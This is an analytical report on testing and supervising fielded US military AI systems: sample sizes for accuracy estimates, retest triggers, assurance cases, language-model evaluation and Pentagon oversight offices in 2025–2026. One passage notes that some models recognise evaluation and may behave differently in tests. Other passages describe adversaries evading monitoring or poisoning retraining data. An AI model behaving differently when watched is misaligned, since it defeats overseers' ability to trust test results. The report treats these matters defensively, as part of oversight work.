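| 25 | 12 percentage points |
| 100 | 6 percentage points |
| 400 | 3 percentage points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labeled cases. With 25 cases, an office can hardly tell a detector that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. The formula is also crude for such a small sample, since its 12-point margin around 90% extends past 100%. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of about 72% to 97%.

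These margins apply separately to each kind of case. A sample of 400 images may contain only 25 from towns, so the office would know little about the model's performance in towns even if the overall figure looked precise. The office can label extra town images, as long as it gives them less weight when calculating the overall result.

Missed vehicles are especially hard to count. In the quiet area described earlier, 20 of 1,000 objects were targets, and the detector found 18 of them among 67 alerts. Checking the 67 alerts would be enough to measure its precision, but finding the two missed targets would require searching the 933 objects it had not flagged. A random sample of 100 of those objects would include neither missed target about four times in five, which would lead the office to conclude that the detector had missed nothing.

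One way around this is to fly drones over friendly vehicles parked at known positions, so the office knows how many the detector should find. This test would probably overstate how well the detector finds enemy vehicles, because they look different and their crews are trying to hide them.

Even a large sample can mislead an office if it is biased. Suppose 80% of images are clear and the other 20% are blurred, and the detector is right on 95% of the clear images and 60% of the blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If analysts label only clear images because they are easier, the office will measure 95%, and labeling thousands more clear images will not correct the error.

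Secrecy makes labels scarcer still. Only people with the right clearance can look at classified images, and they usually have more urgent work. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests some tests for cases without ground truth. In one of these, metamorphic testing, testers make a change that should not affect the answer, such as slightly darkening an image. If the detector marks a vehicle in the original image but not in the darkened one, at least one of its two answers is wrong. Matching answers may still both be wrong.

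### Strikes whose results nobody verifies

When an alert from an unarmed drone leads to a strike by another weapon, someone has to establish what was hit, often from the air and in enemy-held territory. Suppose 100 alerts lead to strikes, and investigators can establish what was hit in 40 of them. If 36 of those 40 targets were military vehicles, the detector was right in 90% of the verified cases. Its accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, because nobody knows what the other 60 strikes hit.

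More strikes of the same kind would not narrow this range, because whether a strike can be verified depends partly on what it hit. A burning ammunition lorry is easy to confirm from its explosions, whereas a wrecked farm vehicle under a collapsed roof may remain unidentified. An office that reports accuracy should therefore report the share of unverified cases alongside it. It could also pick a few strikes at random and investigate them thoroughly, though commanders may be unwilling to risk a patrol or a second drone just to measure accuracy.

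Even good ground truth may arrive late. If an investigation takes three months and developers update the detector every month, the result applies to a model three versions out of date. The log therefore has to record which version produced each alert.

### From an alarm to a restriction

The CDAO recommends that testers and users set performance thresholds that trigger intervention, according to the guidebook, which gives no values for them. The right values depend on the mission. For the invented detector, a plan might contain these retest triggers:

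| What the office watches | Retest trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain index | Above 0.2 | Label 100 images from the terrain that has become more common |
| Military vehicles found | Below 80% of at least 100 labelled vehicles | Stop relying on the detector in that terrain |
| Covered civilian lorries flagged | Above 8% of at least 100 labelled lorries | Have a second analyst check every lorry |
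| Camera or software | Any change | Rerun the fixed test set before the next flight |
| Enemy deception | A credible report of a new method | Copy the method and test the detector against it |

Too many triggers can be as bad as too few. If an office checks ten independent measures every week, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by luck, about 40% of weeks will have at least one false alarm. Staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Waiting until the same measure crosses its limit two weeks running cuts the figure to about 2.5%, but leaves a failing detector in use for another week.

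Someone must also be able to act when an alarm is raised. One participant at the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, an undated self-assessment page, includes a question about whether programmes have clear indicators for retiring a capability, but leaves them to choose the indicators.

The mildest response is to restrict the detector, for example by banning its use over towns while the office labels more images. The office can also roll back to an earlier version, which helps if an update caused the problem. The old version will probably do no better if the enemy or the terrain has changed, and it may not work with the drone's current software.

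When a model is withdrawn, its users go back to whatever they did before. Without the detector, analysts would have to search the video by eye. They may be out of practice, since users often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks. The CDAO wants testers to look for this problem after fielding. A unit that may have to withdraw its detector therefore needs to practise without it. Somebody also has to make sure the detector is withdrawn from every drone, including those with units that are out of contact.

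Engineers can automate part of this with runtime assurance. A decision module checks each input and switches to a simpler, more dependable model when the main one appears unreliable. The trigger might be an image unlike any in the training data, or an output that changes when the input changes very slightly. According to the guidebook, testers must then check the module, the switching and the backup as well as the original model. The added parts can also fail, and may make it harder to find out what went wrong.

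### An enemy who interferes with the monitoring

An enemy who understands the monitoring can try to exploit it, most simply by keeping everything the office measures looking normal. If vehicles stay in the usual terrain but hide under a new kind of netting, the terrain index will not change, and the detector will give no confidence scores for the vehicles it misses.

A more ambitious enemy might trigger an alarm on purpose. It could spread smoke or unusual panels across a valley, making the images look so unfamiliar that the office restricts the detector just before an attack. A response such as adding a second analyst is harder to exploit this way than an automatic shutdown.

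The enemy can also interfere with retraining. If engineers collect new training images from the battlefield, some of the images will show objects the enemy put there. A hundred decoys labelled as real launchers would teach the next version of the model to look for decoys. Engineers can reduce this risk by having analysts check the sources and labels of a random sample of new images before training, so that the enemy cannot predict which images will be checked. But this takes time from the same few analysts who label images for the accuracy estimates.

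### Retraining and retesting

Once the office finds that the detector misses vehicles in towns, engineers can add labelled town images to the training data and retrain the detector. Evaluators should test it on images from flights that were not used in training, since images taken a tenth of a second apart on the same flight are almost identical. CDAO staff warn from experience that testers will "almost certainly" split their data wrongly the first time, and advise them to save some data for later.

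Evaluators then run regression tests, which check that an update has not damaged something that used to work. They test the detector on the old forest and farmland images as well as the new town ones, and search again for its worst failures. If another system uses the detector's output, evaluators should test that connection too.

In back-to-back testing, evaluators run the old and new versions of a model on the same images, which gives a more precise comparison than testing each version on different images. For example, they might use both versions to check whether each of 200 images contains a military vehicle.

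| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 172 | 4 |
| Old version wrong | 16 | 8 |

The old version is right on 176 of the 200 images (88%) and the new one on 188 (94%), an improvement of 6 points. If n is the number of images, b the number that only the new version gets right and c the number that only the old version gets right, the 95% margin on the improvement is about 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or 4.3 points. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 200 images, the margin would be 5.6 points, and the improvement would be barely distinguishable from chance.

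This method also reduces the labelling needed. When both versions give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference in their accuracy. An office could run both versions on 200 unlabelled images and have analysts label only the 20 on which the versions disagree. This would show which version was better, but would not reveal the eight images that both got wrong. Someone should also check whether the four images that only the old version got right have something in common, such as covered loads.

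Before the new version replaces the old one, the office can run it on live images without showing its output to the analyst. It can then give the new version to a few units before the rest, as the guidebook recommends for fielding in general. The remaining units must use the old detector for longer, which is a drawback if it is missing vehicles.

### Approving the detector again

The official who approves the new version needs to know which of the old evidence still applies. An assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim about a system to the evidence for it, can help. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for Pentagon programmes. Several of its authors worked at the CDAO, and others at two research organisations, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

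The framework starts from a general claim that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk as long as people use it within its defined scope. Developers break this into smaller claims, gather evidence for them and submit the case for acceptance. After fielding, acceptance remains valid only while the system stays within its scope, continues to work and poses acceptable risks. The programme has to reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies a possible new risk.

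For the invented detector, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | When someone must renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 85% of military vehicles in each approved terrain | Independent test and recent labelled samples | After an update or a camera change, and every three months |
| It flags no more than 8% of covered civilian lorries | Separate test on covered lorries | After an update, or if local drivers change how they cover loads |
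| Analysts reject most false alerts | Trial with typical analysts | After a change to the display, or if false alerts become much more common |
| Every drone runs the approved version | Software check before take-off | Before every flight |

Retraining the detector would invalidate the first two pieces of evidence. The trial with analysts might still be valid if the new version makes similar mistakes at a similar rate. Moving an unchanged detector to a quieter sector could also invalidate the trial, because a much larger share of the alerts analysts see would be false.

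Kapusta and colleagues describe the process only at a high level, without prescribing test methods, acceptable levels of risk or roles, and they report no trial on a real programme. They expect a clear set of requirements to speed up fielding, which is plausible but has not been tested. An assurance case can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is, because a claim based on 25 labelled images gets as much space in the table as one based on 400. The person who accepts the case needs to see the sample sizes and should not be the person who wrote it.

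### Models that keep learning in use

A model that keeps learning in use can adapt without waiting for engineers, but it can also lose old abilities as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The experiments by Goodman and colleagues were a first step towards a system that would track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers. They trained an image classifier on only 80 images of digits, rotated by 0 to 10 degrees, and tested it on 1,000 images. It correctly classified all the digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, just outside the training range, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees.

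They then let a group of classifiers retrain while the digits kept rotating. Retraining made little difference in the trials they describe as fast change, but in the slow trials it kept the system accurate well beyond its original range. The digits rotated by 10 degrees per step in the fast trials and by 5 to 20 degrees in the slow ones. Those rates overlap, so speed may not be the whole explanation. Each result was an average of only three runs.

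One design keeps a set of parameters in reserve while a second set learns. The second set can replace the reserve only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the reserve is failing. One setting also allows replacement when the reserve is merely performing worse. The operator can also require human approval. A fixed test set shows whether the system is forgetting its earlier training.

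The main danger of letting a system learn in use is that it adds its own confident answers to its training data. If it confidently mistakes a decoy for a launcher, it will learn from that mistake and may become even more confident in it. For the invented detector, it would be safer for engineers to retrain between flights on labels that people had checked, and to test each new set of parameters as an ordinary update. The case for learning in use is strongest when a unit has lost contact for weeks and faces a changing enemy, but then nobody outside the unit can notice if the model learns the wrong thing.

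### Language models and open-ended tasks

The detector has one task and a short list of possible answers, whereas a staff officer can ask a language model to summarise reports, draft an order or rank targets, and may later think of new uses for it. The Department of Defense guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to a later edition. It notes that such models can do things their developers did not train them to do. Testers therefore have to find out how well a model does its planned tasks and which unplanned tasks it can do reliably.

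An office can start by listing the approved tasks and logging what people request. If summaries fall from 50% to 30% of requests while target rankings rise from 20% to 40%, the population stability index is again 0.24. This shift towards the riskier task would deserve attention even if the model had not changed.

How a model is scored depends on its task. Officers can check a summary against the original reports and count the facts that the model left out or invented. Two officers could separately grade a draft order against written criteria. If they often disagree, a small change in the average grade means little. Another language model could grade many more drafts, but it may miss the same things the first model misses. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to combine human and automatic grading, and Rao and colleagues found no settled answer.

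Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so one good answer is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If a model omits a vital fact in 10% of its summaries of a particular report, a single trial will usually miss the problem. Testers have about a 65% chance of seeing the omission at least once in ten trials, and about a 96% chance in thirty.

Some models have recognised that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by using real requests from the logs instead of obviously artificial ones. On a classified network, evaluators again need the right clearances to do this.

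CDAO staff concluded from their test work that generative AI makes it even more important to evaluate the person and the system together. An office could give two groups of officers the same reports, let only one group use the model, and compare the groups' errors and completion times. After an update, it could repeat the exercise with new reports, since officers who remembered the old ones would catch the model's mistakes too easily.

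## The offices responsible in the United States, 2022–2026

Labelling images, comparing versions and renewing an assurance case all take trained staff and money. Several offices in the Department of Defense share this work, and none is responsible for all of it once a model is in service. Since May 2025 the department has cut the Operational Test Director's staff, moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) under a different official and set a target of adopting new commercial models within a month of their release.

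### Central guidance and local execution

The CDAO took on wider duties than the JAIC had. Its charter, DoD Directive 5105.89, calls its head the "principal officer responsible for accelerating the adoption of data, analytics, and AI capabilities" (quoted in Courtney). According to GAO, the directive also makes this officer primarily responsible for overseeing policy on developing and deploying AI. One person therefore both promotes AI and supervises its use, much as the JAIC's director did on a smaller scale.

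In practice the CDAO has mostly been a policy office that writes guidance and provides services such as training. The department's components, including the armed services and defence agencies, have to find their own staff and money to carry out the guidance. If an Army unit's detector began to miss vehicles, the CDAO could offer a test method and the software to run it, but the Army would have to supply the testers, pay for the labels and decide whether to withdraw the detector.

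This division makes some sense, because the Army knows its own vehicles and missions better than a central office does. But it lets components judge their own progress. In its 2023 strategy for adopting AI, the department told them to proceed according to maturity levels they assessed themselves.

The division of responsibilities was unclear well before the changes of 2025. In November 2024 the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) reported that the CDAO was late with its AI policy and with a plan for carrying out the adoption strategy. Without these documents, officials elsewhere did not know clearly what the CDAO was responsible for, and its role was confused with that of the Chief Information Officer.

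Within the CDAO, the Responsible AI Division has the duty closest to supervising systems after they are fielded. Officials told GAO that its task was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers. Components could discuss problems at its Responsible AI Working Council, though the council had no charter and did not meet for most of a year. Military Times reported that the division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Even a full staff of ten could not have monitored the 378 uses of AI that the department counted that month, so the division could at most write methods and help other offices apply them.

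### The organisations that run the tests

Two Pentagon officials oversee testing across the department. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets policy for developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets policy for operational testing and also oversees live-fire testing, which examines how well weapons destroy their targets and survive attack.

The services run most of the tests. The Army Test and Evaluation Command conducts both developmental and operational tests. The Air Force has a Test Center and a separate Operational Test and Evaluation Center, and the Navy has its Operational Test and Evaluation Force. Programme offices can also have their own developmental testers.

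Funding for tests is a weak point in this arrangement once a system is in service. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that, according to Air Force and Navy officials, testers depend on programmes to pay for digital tools because they have no funds of their own for them. A programme office that has already fielded its model may have little money left for tests, and may not want to pay for one that could lead to the model being taken out of use.

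*Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment*, from USD(R&E)'s developmental test office, proposes an approach that would suit learned models better. It would treat testing as a continuum that starts with early research and continues after fielding for systems that keep learning or changing. The department would collect evidence from experiments, exercises and simulations as well as formal tests. In December 2025, however, GAO found that the department had neither written this concept into policy nor adopted it in practice.

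### The cut to the Operational Test Director's staff

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, with no more than one senior executive. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), gave managers seven days to send dismissal notices to everyone else. It also ended contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some of that support back after 60 days.

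Hegseth justified the changes by saying that an internal review had found redundant, non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. The table gives the office's civilian posts by unit, as GAO listed them.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
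|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the original staff differ, possibly because they cover different groups. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. A defence official told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. By any of these counts, the office lost more than half of its civilians at first and had regained only some of the posts by January 2026. The cyber unit got back four of its five lost posts, while the land warfare unit got back one of fifteen.

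The Director's oversight list also shrank. It had held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose, from two or three before the staff cut, depending on which count of posts is right, to nearly four with 45 posts.

Not all of the 92 missing programmes lost supervision they still needed. The reasons for removal included cancellation, merger, completed testing and the office's judgment that it no longer needed to oversee a programme, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Cancelled programmes no longer need testing, but completed testing is a weaker reason to stop overseeing a system with a learned model.

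The rules for the list also leave gaps. The law requires it to include major defence acquisition programmes, most of which qualify by cost, and lets the Director add others, as POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* explains. Cheap software that ranks targets might therefore be listed only if the Director added it, and a Director with too few staff has less reason to do so. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. The office's staff told GAO they worried that the services might use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

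These staff said they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know, and named electronic warfare as one gap. They also lost access to test data for about two months because work had stopped at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the contractor that managed the data. This would be a serious loss for a learned model, since an evaluator needs the old results to tell whether a new version is worse. A reduction in secure office space also made classified programmes harder to oversee.

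The office also lost seniority. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, whose standing with the services was close to a two-star general's. Staff without supervisory grades took over the deputies' roles in addition to their other work. The Director cannot order a unit to stop using a weapon, so the office's influence depends heavily on whether senior officers listen to it.

The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Five months earlier, the Director's office had issued the department's manual on operational tests of AI. The manual excludes generative AI, so it needs a successor, and it is unclear who in the smaller office would write it.

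GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not report a case of this happening. Such a case would be hard to find because undocumented shortcomings do not appear in the records auditors use.

Congress has objected to the cut but has not reversed it. Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to request enough money for the Director's duties. Congress also asked for a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of passing the 2026 appropriations act, and the office had not delivered it by May 2026. In August, members of both armed services committees wrote to Hegseth asking what analysis had justified the cut. They also complained in the letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the department had removed all of the Director's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by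 31 July. Outside researchers had used these reports to learn which weapons performed badly in tests.

### The CDAO's move under research and engineering

In August 2025 the Department of Defense placed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Until then the chief officer had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. In 2021 Congress had moved the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center up to report directly to the Deputy Secretary.

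The move put AI policy and developmental testing under the same official. That could help a programme office, which might otherwise get separate instructions on monitoring from the CDAO and the developmental testers. But it also means that the under secretary responsible for getting AI into use has authority over the rules for testing it. The Operational Test Director remains outside this chain of command, so the loss of the Director's staff matters more.

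CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies in the Responsible AI Division while the restructuring continued.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treats military AI as a race and launches seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026). One, Agent Network, would develop AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel.

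Under the strategy, the CDAO must arrange deliveries so that the latest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models from commercial suppliers, can be in use within 30 days of their public release. Meeting this target will be a primary criterion for buying models in future. The target would affect the language model in Maven but probably not the helicopter engine model.

The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and the security approvals for running software on military networks. It orders the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board cannot waive the Operational Test Director's approval of test plans for major weapon programmes, because Congress wrote that into law. A commercial language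 model is seldom a major weapon programme in itself, so that law may not cover the systems that change fastest.

The strategy also gives the CDAO a power that could make supervision easier. The CDAO can now direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines, whereas the JAIC had to obtain data by agreement. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary. Hegseth intended the power to give developers more data, but the CDAO could also use it to obtain logs and test results from a reluctant programme office.

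The strategy also requires program managers to use modular designs, so that engineers can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. This makes it easier to install an untested model, but also to remove a bad one and restore the previous version.

To judge success, the CDAO must measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. A well-designed measure of mission effect could reveal a failing model, but a model could be deployed quickly and used heavily while its error rate rose. Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission effect.

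### The case for speed

Hegseth and his officials argue that delay, like a faulty system, endangers troops. The strategy claims that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that waiting is more dangerous than using a model that does not always behave as intended. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department now treats obstacles such as slow testing "as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

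If approving the retrained detector in the earlier drone example takes six months, the unit will miss four in ten netted vehicles during that time instead of one in ten, and some of the vehicles it misses may be firing at it.

Software approval is often slow. Courtney reports that the Air Force routinely takes three to six months to authorise software for its networks. The Army's approval for its office network does not cover computers in the field, which need a separate assessment. The services also repeat one another's work, for example when one declines to rely on another's test evidence. According to an August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, a single authorisation takes 12 to 18 months. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, it will have released two newer models by the end of even a six-month review.

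Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wants the department to move as fast as its suppliers. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

Much of this case is sound, but the best-documented delays come from security authorisation, which assesses whether software is safe to put on a network, not whether a detector recognises lorries. The Army could save several months by accepting the Air Force's security review of a model, then use one of those months to test the model on Army images. Hegseth's strategy puts security reviews and performance tests on the same list of blockers, although removing a performance test carries very different risks from removing duplicate paperwork. In the drone example, only a test revealed the extra false alarms on civilian lorries.

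### More updates need more tests

An essay in War on the Rocks supports removing outdated rules but argues that the department has done only half of what is needed. Every new model needs evaluation, so faster adoption increases the demand for testers. On 1 May 2026 the department expanded the number of frontier AI suppliers approved for its most classified networks from one to eight, but according to the essay it did not add evaluation staff or equipment to match.

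Invented figures can illustrate how quickly the testing work grows. Suppose each supplier releases four models a year, the department uses each model for five tasks, and a tester needs six weeks to evaluate one model on one task. One supplier then creates 120 weeks of work a year, enough to require three testers if each works 46 weeks. Eight suppliers create 960 weeks, enough to require 21 testers. The department could reduce the work by approving some models for fewer tasks, but that would limit the broad access promised in the strategy.

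The essay concludes that the Pentagon has far less capacity than it needs to evaluate generative AI independently. It says the Responsible AI office began to build clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff through a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. It raises equal doubts about the office of the Operational Test Director, which has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The evidence for a shortage in these two offices is strong. The services' test organisations might be able to do some of the work, but it is not clear how many of their staff can evaluate a language model.

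Fielding models hastily could also slow their adoption. Soldiers may stop using a model after it makes mistakes that nobody warned them about, and they may then distrust its improved replacement. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the pace-setting projects missed their own July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations, but the essay does not show that testing caused the delay.

### GAO on test policy

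GAO found in its December 2025 report that many of the problems that delay weapons begin when officials approve a programme on optimistic assumptions about how it will perform. The department expected 79 of its major programmes to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability. Programme offices often blame testing for delays because problems appear during tests, but cutting tests would hide these problems without saving the time needed to fix them.

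The auditors checked the department's policies for four practices used by companies that develop complex products quickly. These companies involve testers from the start and test in repeated cycles. They give testers digital twins, which are detailed computer models of the product, and ask users for feedback throughout development. A detector's developers could do the same by testing each version on a simulated drone and having analysts try it every few weeks.

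The department's rules for buying software and meeting urgent needs contained some of these practices, but its rules for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. The services' policies generally added little, and GAO found no evidence that any of the eight programmes whose documents it examined had used the practices.

The report made 13 recommendations to correct these policies. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had addressed none of them by 12 August 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter to Hegseth.

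GAO audited weapons in general, so its report offers little guidance on how to test a learned model. GAO recommends testing earlier and more often to speed up delivery, which suggests that the department does not have to choose between speed and testing. In his acquisition memorandum of November 2025, Hegseth called for modern test facilities, which fits that advice, but also for less oversight of tests. GAO did not assess the memorandum because it had sent its draft report to the department several months earlier.

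### Memorandum 11 and the NSA

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, again demands speed, telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers. It also requires them to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines a robust system as one that keeps performing well in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended conditions. A detector approved only for forests would be unlikely to meet that definition in a desert.

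An essay in War on the Rocks is largely right to object that the memorandum gives no office responsibility for this assurance work and provides no money for it. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties and lawful use, but it does not create or designate a central evaluator. Its plan for an AI test range depends on Congress providing the funds. The one-month deadline for new models comes from Hegseth's January strategy, not from this memorandum as the essay claims.

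The memorandum does name the officials responsible for one testing task. The Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October 2026 to submit the standard test methods mentioned earlier. The NSA's Computer Security Center did similar work in the 1980s, but it also rated individual products, while the memorandum calls only for methods. Two White House officials must review the methods before any publication, and much of the material may stay classified.

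The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and repairing a system whose performance has declined by accident or through an attack. This is close to a definition of supervision after fielding. But the published text never uses the term again, so it assigns the duty to no one. The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may assign it.

### A new evaluation harness

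In early 2026 the department began looking for equipment that could test models as fast as they were released. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, worked with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on a tender named Mystic Depot. Bids were due by 24 March.

According to ExecutiveGov, the tender asks for a harness that can connect to any supplier's model, run evaluations and produce reports, and for a method for writing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scoring rules) for unclassified, secret and top secret work. Suppliers should not be able to raise their scores by training for a benchmark, so its designers would have to hide some questions from them and replace others regularly.

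The harness should also simulate enemy attacks, poor communications and missing information. Defense News correspondent Michael Peck reports that evaluators must be able to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. That comparison would be especially useful for a tool that drafts orders, because a model can write a good draft and still make an officer less careful.

Unlike the JAIC's harness, the new one would also cover agents (AI systems that carry out several steps on their own) and the people who use them. In the calculation above, a harness that reduced each evaluation from six weeks of a tester's time to one would cut the staff needed for eight suppliers from 21 to about four. The harness would save less on trials with officers, because these take the officers' time as well as the testers'.

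These are specifications in a tender, so they do not show that a working system exists. A finished system, like the JAIC's harness, would need a steady supply of new cases from the field.

### A temporary team created by Congress

Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a cross-functional team, with members from different parts of the department, to assess and oversee AI models. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team, and the department must also designate functional leads for uses of AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. Each lead would presumably answer for one field, such as intelligence or logistics.

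According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the team must write an assessment framework for the whole department. The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2026 as the deadline for forming the team and June 2027 for finishing the framework. The department must then assess its major AI systems by 2028 and brief Congress, and the team ends by 2030. These dates need confirming against the act, because AGORA's summary was still awaiting a second editor's check and a wiki is a weak source for legal deadlines.

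These duties could fill part of the gap left by the software rules, which set no threshold for retraining or new approval. A common framework could also let the Navy reuse the Air Force's evidence about an engine model. However, the team's job is to set standards, assess systems and inform Congress, and nothing in these accounts indicates that it can withdraw a model from a unit.

The timetable is slow compared with the department's other targets. The department set its 30-day goal for new models in January 2026, about 17 months before the framework is due. A supplier that releases a model every three months would deliver five or six in that time, and each programme office would have to decide for itself how to assess them. The team's leader also has the same conflict of interest as the JAIC's testers, because that officer has to meet the 30-day target and a strict framework would make it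 harder to reach.

It is unclear whether the department formed the team by its June 2026 deadline, or who belongs to it besides its leader. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was short of staff at the time, so qualified members may have been hard to find.

Congress created a separate task force in section 1534 to develop AI sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for experiments and training. A sandbox would let testers study a new model before anyone connected it to live data. This could give them a head start on the 30-day target if the sandbox held realistic military data and the testers had permission to use it.

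Two proposals in a House Armed Services subcommittee draft for fiscal 2027 would further affect this work: a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether either will become law. The reporting programme could be the more useful for supervising fielded systems, because a unit that finds a fault has little way of knowing whether other units have found it too.

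## What is known about supervision of systems in use

A survey of ten projects is the most direct public evidence on whether the Pentagon supervises its AI after fielding. In its report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review of the Responsible AI programme, and GAO published the results on 14 October 2026.

### Ten components and ten uses

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one selected use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the study, lists the ten parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The ten uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. KJZZ reported that others processed surveillance or helped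 with tactical decisions.

Officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO's summaries of the projects extend to March 2026.

| Subject | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Risks of using the system in operations | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
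| Requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said they were not |
| Oversight bodies set up in guidance, or begun | 9 |
| Oversight activities set up in guidance, or begun | 7 |

None of the officials said that a system would go unmonitored. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ that some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so the three officials who did not know may not have had a support plan yet. Another office may also have been responsible for monitoring. Either way, it is a bad sign when the people building a system do not know who will check it, because they decide early on whether it will record the data that monitoring needs. The seven positive answers were only forecasts, which an official could give in good faith without having a baseline, a threshold or money for labelling images.

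Six offices had identified risks, so they had at least looked for them. The other four had not, but this does not show that their tools were harmless, because they may not have looked very hard.

Accounts of the officials' answers about the tenets differ slightly. KJZZ reports that four officials said their requirements weren't "aligned" with the tenets, while EconoTimes reports that no requirement in those four cases matched them, which would be worse. Neither version shows that a project broke a rule. Czyz said of the document that contains the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." A project can monitor its model well without mentioning the tenets in its requirements.

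In the survey, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where many targeting models run. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An evaluator can still score such a model on a secret test set, but will have trouble working out why it fails or which untested conditions are likely to cause problems.

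GAO's survey is too small and selective to give a rate for the whole department. It covered ten of the 378 known uses of AI, and CDAO officials thought the total was probably higher. GAO did not choose the ten at random, and even in a random sample of that size, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The survey also relied on officials' descriptions of their own projects and did not test any model. It does establish that there was uncertainty about monitoring in several parts of the department in the summer of 2025, before the January 2026 strategy required the department to move faster.

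### The unfinished programme behind the survey

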